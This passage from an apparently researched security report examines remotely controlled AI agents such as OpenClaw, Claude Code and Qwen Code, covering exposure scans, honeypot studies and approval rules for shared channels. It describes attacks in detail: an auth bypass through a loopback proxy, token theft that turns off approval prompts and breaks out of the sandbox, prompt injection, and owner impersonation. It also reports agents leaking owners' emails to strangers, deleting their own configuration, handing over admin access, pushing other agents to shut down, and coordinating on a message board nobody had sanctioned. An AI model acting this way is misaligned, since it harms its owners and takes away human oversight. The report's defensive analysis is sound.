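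A vendor could guard against that by making approval-free mode depend on a working link. If the phone and laptop lost contact for ten minutes, for example, the agent would go back to asking for approval. This would reverse the usual proposal for an autonomy interlock, which lowers autonomy when the link opens. It would also stall many harmless jobs whenever a phone ran out of battery. And a signal that the phone sends automatically shows only that the phone is on, while its owner may be asleep.

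## How many agents can be reached over the network, and what attackers did

A ban on unattended agents with exposed control channels would do the most good if strangers could reach many agents and often tried to hijack them. Published figures tend to conflate four conditions. An agent is reachable if a stranger who connects to its control channel gets any response. It is unauthenticated if the stranger can then use it without a credential. It is vulnerable if its software has a known, exploitable flaw. It has been attacked only if somebody has tried to misuse it.

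The research behind *Beyond the Hype*, from the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, counted more than 28,000 internet addresses where an OpenClaw control panel was reachable. Çelebi (2026) used this number in April to report that hackers were "compromising more than 28,000 systems worldwide" through OpenClaw, but SecurityScorecard hadn't reported 28,000 break-ins.

### How a scan recognizes a control panel

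An internet-wide scan tries the same port on every public address. OpenClaw's Gateway normally uses port 18789. When a machine answers, the scanner requests its web page and looks for something distinctive. For *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the scanning company Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the agent's two earlier names. Criminal IP explains another method, in which the scanner computes a hash of the favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. The hash works like a fingerprint, so the scanner can search for other servers with the same one.

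The count varies considerably with the search method. Censys's search on 31 January 2026 left out the title "OpenClaw Control", introduced by a name change a day or two earlier, so it would have missed the newest installations. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances by title and, by the time it finished writing, 40,214 by favicon. Only 23,505 of the favicon matches showed an active control panel. The rest served the right icon, which is weaker evidence that a stranger could reach a working agent.

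Duplicates inflate the totals too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances were on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address. One machine can answer on several ports and be counted more than once. SecurityScorecard's breakdown by hosting company has a similar problem, since the counts for the ten largest companies add up to 7,122 in a sample of 4,574 addresses.

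Some of the machines are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) found one decoy among 635 panels and noted that it had 25 open ports. SecurityScorecard says the machines it found weren't decoys, but it doesn't describe a test for decoys.

### OpenClaw counts from January to March 2026

Censys saw the number of reachable instances grow from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week at the end of January. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the security company Bitsight scanned the default port across the whole internet every day from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 distinct instances. A cumulative total like this includes machines that their owners had already shut down, so it can't be compared directly with Censys's count for a single day.

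SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's first figures on 9 February. Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat intelligence, said in the company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that exposure usually falls after a first scan as owners fix their machines, but that OpenClaw's kept rising because so many new users were arriving.

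By 31 March, according to longform.social, Censys had confirmed 63,070 instances, nearly three times its January figure. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since the later count reportedly used certificates and response patterns as well as page titles. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, repeats a late-March figure of more than 500,000, about eight times Censys's count. Censys published the exact search behind its January figure, but the 500,000 figure comes with no comparable account of its method, so "tens of thousands" is the safer summary.

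| Date in 2026 | Source | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | Modat | Control panels found by web search | 635 |
| 31 January | Censys | Pages with either of two titles | 21,639 |
| 27 January–8 February | Cruz | Distinct instances over the whole period, default port only | Over 30,000 |
| Reported 9 February | SiliconANGLE, from SecurityScorecard | Unique addresses | 28,663 |
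| 31 March | longform.social, from Censys | Instances recognized by several features | 63,070 |
| Late March | *ASTELD*, from other reports | "Internet-facing" instances | Over 500,000 |

All these counts date from the first months of OpenClaw's popularity and are a poor guide to late 2026. They also include only agents whose owners opened a port. Claude Code's Remote Control accepts no incoming connections, so these scans would never find the developer's laptop from the earlier example, however badly the developer protected the account. Many OpenClaw owners reportedly use tunnels from the network company Cloudflare, and Censys knew of no reliable figure for how many do.

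Most of the exposed machines are probably not laptops. Censys found at least 30% of them on Alibaba's cloud, and SecurityScorecard later put the share at 45%. Cruz suggests that many belong to people who rented a cheap server to try the agent out. A rented server may hold fewer private files than a laptop, but its owner often connects it to email, chat and code accounts, and a hijacker gets access to those too. Cruz also found some instances at healthcare, finance and government organizations.

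### Panels that ask for a login, and a fault that skipped it

Most of the instances Censys found required a token to see or do anything. Far fewer agents would therefore accept commands from anyone than can be reached over the network, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. HackingPassion reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found over 1,800 panels with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and that eight were completely open. That is under half a percent, but the rate is meaningful only if O'Reilly tested the login on every panel.

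An agent that asks for a token may still be unsafe. In February, Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token, which someone guessing passwords would try very early.

Until late January, OpenClaw had two faults that could remove the login. The first was that the Gateway defaulted to no authentication if the owner had set neither a token nor a password. The second affected owners who had put the Gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts visitors' connections and passes their requests on to another server. People often install one to add encryption and make a loopback-only service available from outside.

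Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, trace this second fault through OpenClaw's source code. Suppose an owner runs the proxy and the Gateway on the same machine:

1. A stranger connects to the proxy from another country.
2. The proxy opens a second connection, to the Gateway, over loopback.
3. The Gateway checks where this second connection comes from and finds 127.0.0.1, the machine's own address.
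4. It treats the stranger as someone sitting at the machine and doesn't ask for a login.

OpenClaw's present start-up rule wouldn't catch this mistake, because the Gateway really is listening only on loopback.

OpenClaw's developers fixed both faults on 26 January, after O'Reilly reported the proxy problem. The fix introduced the Gateway's check for proxy headers. Judging by the published code, a proxy that adds no header would still look local, though the Gateway now also requires a token or password by default.

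The fix helped only people who installed it. Cruz saw installations under the older name Moltbot still increasing in early February, and those versions let an owner run with no authentication. Like OpenClaw, GPUStack, which manages clusters of graphics processors, trusted loopback too much, according to Brandefense. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the GPUStack flaw among those that attackers are known to have used.

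MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that catalogs attacks on AI systems, reports that in January a researcher used an exposed OpenClaw panel to read stored credentials. The researcher also chatted with the agent and got it to act with root privileges inside its container.

### What "vulnerable" meant in the OpenClaw figures

SecurityScorecard initially reported 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, which means that an attacker could run their own programs on the machine. A later update to its report gives 15,200, about 35% of the addresses it had found by then. Taking over an instance through any of the three flaws SecurityScorecard lists seems to require more than just connecting to it. For CVE-2026-25253, the owner has to click a malicious link. Another flaw involves a crafted project path in the Mac app. The third lets an attacker escape a Docker sandbox, which presumably helps only someone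 who can already run commands inside it.

The three flaws were still serious, and attack code for all of them was public. OpenClaw fixed them on 29 January, around the time it last changed its name. SecurityScorecard found that 78% of the active panels still had an older name in their titles, and took this as a sign that most owners hadn't updated.

Owners who updated in January still needed to install later updates. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 121 published security advisories for the Gateway's interface, up from 40 in February. They make up about a quarter of the OpenClaw advisories in the study, and 54 of them are rated high or critical. The number rose partly because so many people were looking for flaws in a suddenly famous program. But the Gateway is also where strangers can connect, and a flaw there can let them in despite a strong token.

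SecurityScorecard's figures for "prior breach activity" are much weaker evidence. They rose from 549 instances in the first report to 53,300 in the later version, which is more than the 42,900 addresses in the same summary. SecurityScorecard says a match means that the organization hosting the machine appears in earlier breach records. Someone who rents a server from a large cloud company could match for that reason alone, even if no attacker had ever accessed their agent.

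### Tool servers and model servers

Academic researchers have mostly scanned two related kinds of software. One is the server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that agents use to call outside tools such as databases and email. An MCP server carries out the agent's actions, but it isn't usually the channel through which the owner instructs the agent. A stranger who reaches the server directly can therefore sometimes perform those actions without involving the agent.

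Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 candidate servers from two search engines for internet devices. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept only the 7,973 that replied correctly, 28% of the total. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Checking replies this way is more careful than matching a title or an icon.

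Of the live servers, 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of these and found that most were tests or demonstrations that held nothing sensitive. But one was a company's customer database, which its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 41% figure therefore doesn't show how many servers expose sensitive data.

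Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested how servers behave. In four rounds during July 2026, each covering up to 4,110 candidate addresses, Padilla confirmed 640 working MCP servers, tested 414 of them and found 68 flaws worth reporting. Of the tested servers, 92% lacked OAuth, a standard way of logging in through an existing account. Servers without OAuth aren't necessarily open. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but many of those required a fixed token or key instead.

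Padilla also found 687 tools across the confirmed servers that offered shell command execution without access controls. Per-action approval usually happens in the agent's own software before it calls a tool, so a stranger who calls one of these tools directly would bypass both that approval and any autonomy interlock in the agent.

Padilla also found that 42% of the servers confirmed in one round were gone three days later. If OpenClaw machines come and go at a similar rate, cumulative counts will greatly exceed the number online on any one day. The same gap appears for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a Shodan search that found nearly 20,000 reachable Ollama servers, and another study that counted a cumulative 152,137 over 362 days.

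### What intruders did to decoys

Scans identify systems that could be attacked, but to observe actual attacks, researchers put a decoy server online and record every connection to it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, so every connection is at least suspicious, though many come from other people's scanners.

Fogel and Cohen of Pillar Security set up a decoy OpenClaw Gateway in January. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones bypassed the language model and connected to the Gateway directly. They typically checked that it was real, listed its agents and connected devices, then requested its configuration and chat history. Some claimed the administrative and approval scopes, which on a real Gateway would have let them answer the agent's prompts in the owner's place.

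In the versions that Fogel and Cohen examined, the configuration contained the owner's passwords and keys for AI services and chat apps in readable form. The Gateway sent this configuration to any client it accepted, without any action by the agent. Requiring the owner to approve each of the agent's actions therefore doesn't protect against this kind of theft, but an authentication interlock does.

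The study is small. All the traffic came from seven addresses, and one of them sent 67% of it. The attempts to run commands directly used a message format that OpenClaw doesn't support, so they would have failed on a real Gateway.

Later decoys suggest that interest in OpenClaw itself was modest. In *Scanning for AI Models*, Bruneau (2026) describes probes for "openclaw" and other AI names that SANS Internet Storm Center sensors began recording on 10 March. A month later, the probes all appeared to come from a single address. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026), a series of daily reports from a set of decoy control panels, lists 42 events from eight sources on 24 May, all generic probes. It lists 25 events for 4 June and six for 15 June. No one tried a password on any of the three days.

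Attackers did much more to a decoy MCP server that required no login. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarizes the results, which an unnamed research team collected between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the server and 596 of them communicated with it over MCP, but only 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and searched the server's store of secrets 248 times. Four tried to break out of the container. Tool calls grew from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Somebody later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models.

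In the earlier made-up example, an open channel had a 1 in 100 chance of being taken over each year. For a server that runs commands and has no login, the chance seems to be close to 1, since 24 different sources exploited this decoy within three months. That estimate rests on a second-hand account of only one server. It also doesn't apply to a channel with a strong token, where an attacker first has to steal the token or find a flaw.

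The largest decoy study with a full public account concerns Ollama. Elzer and colleagues ran four imitation servers, two in a commercial data center and two on a university network, for 84 days from 29 June 2026. They logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for the server's version or its list of models. Many of the rest were trivial sums and greetings, probably sent to check that a model was working.

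A small share of the traffic was plainly hostile. Visitors tried to make the decoy servers fetch cloud credentials and private SSH keys, and hid cryptocurrency miners in the definitions of new models. In 27 requests, someone tried to plant a message asking the owner for a bitcoin "donation". Others offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently hoping to use it as an agent on the server. The decoys had no real model behind them, so Elzer and colleagues could record what people attempted but not whether it would have worked.

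### Hijacked agents, stolen keys and free computing power

Some decoys did run the intruders' commands. The cloud security company Wiz ran imitations of several AI tools for 90 days and reported the results in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (August 2026). On four kinds of agent software, attackers sent prompts designed to make the agent run a shell command. The first command only contacted a server the attacker controlled, which confirmed that the agent had run it. The attacker then had the agent download further instructions from a public text-sharing site, and the successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the machine.

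Of these studies, Wiz's comes closest to the disputed combination, because the agents took instructions from strangers and evidently ran commands without a person stopping them. But Wiz doesn't say how it had configured approvals or how many attempts failed. It also didn't capture the prompts, so it inferred their likely wording from the commands that ran.

Intruders also attacked LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's software to AI providers and stores the keys for all of them. One flaw let in anyone who presented any token, even the letter "x". Attacks on a decoy don't establish that ordinary owners are attacked too, but Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack on a real victim and concluded with high confidence that the attackers had probably got in through an exposed LiteLLM gateway. They searched for secrets, collected data and quickly began using the victim's computing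 power.

Attackers seem to be mainly after computing power and access to AI models. Techzine reports that Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions on model and MCP servers in December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign whose operators found open servers, tested them and resold access. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a group that ran five agents through other people's exposed servers after its own paid credits ran out. This kind of theft can work even if the victim's agent isn't in approval-free mode, or if the victim has no agent.

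### Whether the agents were running without approval

Scans rarely record an agent's autonomy level because the approval setting is behind the login. To read it, a researcher would have to enter a stranger's system without permission. None of the OpenClaw counts above separates agents that ask before acting from agents that don't, so they measure exposure but not the combination of exposure and autonomy that a bar would forbid.

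The only approval setting that any of the decoy studies clearly records belonged to an attacker, who was using OpenAI's Codex in its most permissive configuration to build a scanner for exposed LiteLLM servers. Zenity saw the session because the attacker had accidentally routed it through one of Zenity's sensors.

Vendors are better placed to measure the combination because they can count the sessions that use approval-free mode and a remote link at once. Knowing the share of sessions that use each one isn't enough to calculate the overlap. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. If a hypothetical 10% of sessions had a phone connected, the share with both could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

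A decoy experiment could measure how much an approval requirement hinders intruders who have already logged in. Researchers would put pairs of agents online with the same weak login, identical except that only one asks for approval before running a command, and compare how often intruders got a command to run. Half of the agents that ask for approval should let the remote user answer the prompts, and half should accept answers only from the host machine's own keyboard, since an intruder who can approve their own commands may do as well as one who faces no prompts.

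## What happens when several people or agents share one control channel

Authentication is easiest to justify as a safeguard when only one person can log in, but many control channels are shared. A developer may connect a phone, a laptop and a colleague's browser to the same session. A team may put an agent in a group chat where any member can give it work. Agents may also send each other instructions while a person reads only the final report.

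Each extra user adds another account that a thief can steal. In the made-up figures used earlier, one developer's login had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken over in a year, after allowing for leaked tokens. If ten people can instruct the agent and each has that risk, the chance that a thief gets at least one account in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 in 100, the same as for a channel open to the internet. Logins also don't protect the owner from a legitimate user who is careless or wants something the owner doesn't.

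### Qwen Code's shared session

In Qwen Code version 0.17.0, every device that connects to the server joins the same session by default. All of them see the same conversation, file changes and approval prompts. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder while three devices are connected:

1. The server sends the request to all three, with an ID.
2. Each device shows the prompt.
3. The first answer to reach the server decides, and the server notifies every device that somebody has answered.
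4. A later answer gets a "not found" error, even if it was a refusal.

Sharing one control channel between a person's phone and laptop is convenient and doesn't reduce safety. Qwen considers sharing acceptable when every client belongs to the same person or to trusted collaborators, and advises against sharing the token with anyone else.

Anyone with the token can answer any pending request in any session they can see, so two colleagues working on separate jobs can approve each other's commands. Each client also supplies its own name, which the server doesn't verify, so the owner can't rely on that name to find out who approved a bad command.

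One client can also turn off the approval prompts for everyone, because the token that lets it answer them also lets it change the approval mode. Qwen was planning a version in which someone at the terminal works alongside remote clients. That person could switch the agent to YOLO mode, and the remote clients would not be notified.

### Two people answering one prompt

Suppose the developer shares a session with a colleague. Out of 100 harmful requests, the developer would mistakenly approve 5. The colleague rarely reads the prompts and would approve 60. Not reading is quick, so the colleague answers first 80% of the time. When the first answer wins, the share of harmful requests that get through is

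0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49

The developer working alone would have let through 5%. With a less careful colleague sharing the channel, the rate is 49%. It would fall only to 48% if the developer never made another mistake, but to 5% if the colleague were as careful as the developer. The level of protection depends mostly on the less careful person, and even more so the faster that person answers.

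Other rules give very different results. The table uses the same made-up figures, with people judging independently. The last row adds a second colleague as careless as the first. In the right-hand column, a thief has one colleague's login and uses it to approve every harmful request immediately.

| Who must approve | Harmful requests approved, no thief | Harmful requests approved, with a thief |
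|---|---|---|
| **Whoever answers first** | 49% | Nearly 100% |
| **The developer only** | 5% | 5% |
| **Both people** | 3% | 5% |
| **Two out of three people** | 38% | 62% |

A majority vote does badly because most voters are careless. Requiring both people to approve looks best, but the 3% is probably optimistic, since people check less carefully when they expect someone else to check too. Waiting for both is also slow. If each person answers within ten minutes half the time, the agent gets both answers in that time for only a quarter of its requests, compared with three-quarters under first-answer-wins. Using a named approver is nearly as safe and requires only one answer, but the job stalls whenever that person is asleep.

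In May 2026, Qwen Code's developers were working on four policies for a shared control channel: first-responder, designated, consensus and local-only (doudouOUC, 2026, *docs(developers): add daemon-mode developer deep-dive documentation set*). The code was still on a development branch. By default, the consensus policy requires approval from more than half of the voters (⌊M/2⌋ + 1 of M), so if there are only two, both must approve.

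M appears to be the number of voters present when the agent makes the request. If so, a thief who connects when nobody else is online is the only voter and therefore has a majority. The owner can instead require a fixed number of approvals, but that works only if the server can tell voters apart. In version 0.17.0, clients share one token and choose their own names, so a thief could presumably connect twice and vote twice. Qwen listed separate credentials for each client among its planned features.

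OpenClaw was designing a form of named approver in mid-2026. Its *Multi-surface operator approvals* keeps the rule that the first valid answer wins, but lets a request include a list of devices allowed to answer it. If there is a list, the requesting device must be on it to approve the request. If there is no list, that device may approve its own request, so the person who gives an order can also approve it. Anyone with the administrative scope can answer with or without a list. OpenClaw's shared token carries that scope in at least one interface, so someone who stole the token could probably ignore the list.

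OpenClaw's design handles late answers better than Qwen Code 0.17.0 does. The database changes a request only if it is still pending, and someone who answers too late sees which decision took effect. A request that times out counts as refused. According to the design document, OpenClaw's released software did not yet follow all of these rules.

A rule that requires more than one person to approve an action also has to cover changes to the agent's autonomy level. If deleting a folder takes two approvals but switching to approval-free mode takes only one, a thief or an impatient colleague can switch modes and delete the folder without a second approval.

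### An agent in a group chat

In a group chat, people instruct the agent by writing to it, often without a separate login. Whoever manages the chat's membership therefore also decides who can reach the agent, perhaps without realizing it. Qwen Code has supported remote operation through chat apps since version 0.14.0, which added connections to Telegram, WeChat and DingTalk.

OpenClaw warns that when several people can message one agent with tools, each of them can direct it to use the same permissions. Giving each person a separate session keeps their conversations private but doesn't limit what they can make the agent do. For example, if the agent can read the finance folder, an intern who can message the agent can in effect read it too, even if they aren't allowed to open it themselves.

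The security company Tenable describes two ways to handle permissions in the workplace chat service Slack. Slack's own GitHub integration uses the account of the person who calls it, so it sees only what that person can see. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, has its own identity with permissions that an administrator sets once, and everyone who tags it in a channel uses the same credential. Companies can still require people to sign in and can restrict who may direct it.

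A shared credential suits a job that belongs to the whole team and must continue when a member is on vacation. But the administrator has to choose permissions that are safe for the least trusted person in the channel, and review them whenever somebody joins. Personal credentials avoid this problem when one person makes a single request. They work less well in a long thread, because an agent using a senior engineer's account also reads everyone else's messages. A junior member's message could influence a command that runs with the engineer's permissions. A cautious rule would limit the agent to actions that every contributor to the thread is allowed to take, which might be very few in a busy channel.

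Removing someone from a chat may not undo their instructions. According to Qwen, when a request implies a lasting task, such as checking a code change every hour, Qwen Code saves the task to disk and restores it the next time it starts. An owner who removes someone should therefore also check the agent's scheduled tasks.

### Twenty researchers and six OpenClaw agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on agents that take orders from people other than their owners in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each in its own virtual machine with email, lasting memory and unrestricted shell access. Four ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes 11 main cases and five attacks that failed.

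Each agent had an owner, who controlled its configuration. The web interface required a token, but the other researchers could reach the agents without one, by email or through Discord, a group chat service. They were legitimate users of those channels but had no authority over the agents.

The agents carried out most of what these non-owners asked, including listing and transferring files and running shell commands. In one case, a researcher told an agent named Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's mail, but when asked for the emails themselves, it provided them without removing the number or bank details.

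Per-action approval might not have prevented those leaks. Many agents can read files and messages without asking for approval, and if the agent puts what it has read into a chat reply, there may be no further action to approve. Limiting who can instruct the agent, or what it can read, would help more.

The agents also had trouble recognizing their owners. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash rejected the impersonation in the channel where the two had already been talking, because it compared the account's permanent user ID with the earlier one. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access.

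Discord had authenticated the account correctly. The agent failed because it inferred ownership from a name and a tone of voice. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. That would help, but these agents could edit their own instructions, so a non-owner might persuade one to change the ID. A check in the software that delivers the messages would be safer, because persuading the model would not change the check.

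An owner who was present could quickly undo some of the damage. One researcher used a genuine privacy complaint to pressure Ash into larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server. When the owner said Ash could stay, it immediately reversed its decision.

Some defenses held. The two agents running on Claude refused to hand over their configuration files. In another test, an agent rejected disguised commands, instructions hidden in an image, and more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

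Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. They left some unsuccessful attempts out of the paper, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. The worst failures involved agents on Kimi K2.5, but the researchers didn't run the same attacks on both models, so this is poor evidence about which is safer. The study also had no comparison group of agents that asked their owners for approval. It does establish that a correct login on a shared channel is not enough protection if the agent takes orders from everyone who has one.

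### Messages between agents

A message from another agent can pass every identity check and still carry an attacker's instructions, because the sender may have picked them up from a web page or a stranger. Agents increasingly work in teams. In Qwen's teams, members automatically report to a leader when they finish, and the leader summarizes the results for the user. A user who reads only that summary may never see the message that caused a bad command.

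*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent, Ash, that spread a researcher's instructions to other agents. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the linked page, and later added "holidays" with special rules, one of which told Ash to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence them too.

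Agents can waste each other's time even without hidden instructions. A non-owner asked Ash and an agent called Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, a trivial cost, but Flux also set up a scheduled job with no end date to check for new messages. But one of the Claude agents warned its partner that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Cutting off all communication between agents would also prevent such warnings.

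Vendors can check a message when an agent sends it or when another agent receives it. In Claude Code's Auto mode, a classifier reviews every message to another agent before delivery, according to Anthropic. This applies from version 2.1.222 onward, and also in Plan mode when the classifier is reviewing commands. But a sender in approval-free mode has no classifier, so the receiving side needs its own check.

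Claude Code reportedly has a narrow autonomy interlock for messages between a user's own sessions. By default, a session in approval-free mode holds an incoming message until the user approves it, unless the sending session reports that it is in approval-free mode too. While the message is held, the receiving session stays in approval-free mode and continues its own job.

Suppose the developer has one session in Manual mode, reading web pages about the failing tests, and another in approval-free mode, fixing the tests. The first session reads a malicious page with instructions to install a program. If it tried to run the install command, the developer would get a prompt and could refuse. If it could pass the command to the second session, the command would run without a prompt. Holding the message prevents this. The exemption makes sense because a hijacked sender that is already in approval-free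 mode could run the command itself.

That reasoning assumes both sessions can access the same things. If the sender runs in a container and the receiver runs directly on the laptop, the exemption lets a hijacker use the second session to access files the container was supposed to protect. A safer rule would compare what the two sessions can access as well as their modes.

The rule also depends on the sender reporting its mode truthfully. That report is fairly trustworthy if Claude Code's software fills it in, but very unreliable if the model writes it, since a hijacked model could write anything. Someone also has to be available to approve the held message. A message held overnight would wait until morning unless it could be approved from the phone, but then a thief with the phone could release it.

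A message from a person's connected phone, unlike one from another agent, reaches a session in approval-free mode without being held. Anthropic may reasonably assume that a signed-in phone is in its owner's hands, while another agent could be repeating something it has just read. But this means that only the login protects the phone's messages.

Interlocks like this one cover only the channels a vendor knows about. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe OpenAI agents that coordinated on a message board nobody had sanctioned. Two agents that can write to the same folder, repository or web page can also exchange instructions there, and only limits on what each agent can reach would stop them.

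## Whether approval prompts protect a hijacked session

If software barred remote control of unattended agents, a connected agent would go back to asking for approval. How well this protects the owner from someone who has taken over the channel depends on who can answer the prompts and how carefully they read them.

### What the intruder can do besides give orders

Approval prompts protect against an intruder who can only instruct the agent, such as a stranger in a group chat, as long as the prompts go somewhere the intruder can't reach. If the owner is asleep, any action that needs approval waits until they wake up and respond.

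Approval prompts give almost no protection against an intruder who can answer them or switch them off. Someone who has stolen the login of a connected phone can usually answer them, and in Qwen Code and HAPI, anyone with the token can switch them off.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of hijacking the session in any month, and an owner who sees a harmful request refuses it 70% of the time. If only someone at the machine can answer prompts, the monthly chance of harm is

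0.01 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.003, or 0.3%

If the intruder can answer the prompts, or approval is off, the chance is the full 1%. Over a year, that comes to about 11.4%, compared with about 3.5% if approval is on and the intruder can't answer the prompts.

The monthly figure is 0.3% if the intruder tries only once. If the intruder makes three attempts and the owner judges each request independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the monthly figure rises to 0.66%. If the owner cuts the connection after refusing the first strange request, the figure stays at 0.3%. Vendors could encourage that reaction by showing in each prompt which device sent the order and when.

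### The OpenClaw token that could turn off the prompts

In late January 2026, researchers at the security company depthfirst found a flaw in OpenClaw that let outsiders change the agent's safety settings. OSV's advisory *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) rates the severity of the flaw (CVE-2026-25253) 8.8 out of 10. An OpenClaw owner can control the agent from a browser page that stores the Gateway's token. A malicious website could make that page send the token to an attacker, who then had an operator's access to the Gateway and could change its configuration and run commands on its host.

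According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, the attacker could use the token to turn off approval prompts and to move the agent's commands out of their Docker container onto the machine itself. The attack took milliseconds after the owner opened the malicious page, and the owner didn't have to approve anything.

Keeping approval and isolation switched on made an owner no safer, because the same token gave control of both. Keeping the Gateway on loopback didn't help either, because the attacker could reach it through the owner's browser.

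OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which asks the owner to confirm a new Gateway address before the page connects to it. On 4 February, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. It advised people who had visited untrusted sites with an older version to replace their tokens.

The fix stopped this leak but doesn't seem to have made a stolen token less powerful. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (July 2026) describes another flaw that let OpenClaw send Gateway credentials to an address supplied by the model, though only one on the same machine. According to the advisory, OpenClaw still follows a "trusted-operator model", in which anyone authenticated as an operator is trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as an approval rule or a sandbox.

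### Keeping the autonomy setting out of reach

If approval is meant to protect the owner from someone who has taken over the control channel, nobody should be able to change the autonomy setting or turn approval off through that channel. The same applies to the sandbox settings and the list of devices that may approve actions.

Leaving the setting off the phone's menu helps, but an intruder may still be able to change it through the agent. An agent with shell access may be able to edit its own settings file or type into the terminal where it is running, and an intruder who can only give it instructions could ask it to do either.

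Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists changes to the agent's own permission settings among the actions that Claude Code's classifier blocks by default. Anthropic's *Permission modes* also lists keystrokes that the agent sends to its own terminal window to operate Claude Code's interface. In bypass mode the classifier doesn't run, and even changes to files that Claude Code otherwise protects go through immediately.

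The setting is better kept in a file that only an administrator's account can change, with the agent running under an ordinary account. A control that software can't operate, such as a physical switch, is better still.

### Why a 93% approval rate doesn't measure missed harm

Even if only the owner can answer prompts, approval protects a session only to the extent that the owner pays attention to them. When Anthropic explained auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97%.

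These rates alone don't show how many harmful requests people approve. If five of 1,000 requests are harmful, an owner who refuses those five and 65 harmless ones accepts 93%, but so does an owner who approves all five and refuses 70 harmless ones. A 93% acceptance rate would prove that some harmful requests were approved only if more than 7% of all requests were harmful.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users presumably reject most of those plans because they are poor rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people do push back when they can judge what they are shown.

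Individual requests are often hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a project's setup script. It looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. An intruder who can put harmful code in such a script only needs the owner to approve an ordinary-looking command.

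The same study examined 290 reports of problems between agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports involved both.)

Many users also approve commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands as of June 2026. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node command, which in practice means almost anything. The rules also apply to an intruder's commands, so a hijacked session in Manual mode may produce fewer prompts than the owner expects. Auto mode does not apply the broadest rules.

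The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue rather than trust, which is a problem for software that learns what to allow from past approvals.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people, who often didn't notice lapses in their oversight at the time, though they could describe them afterward. An owner's belief that they read every prompt is therefore weak evidence that they do.

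### Two experiments with unwanted requests

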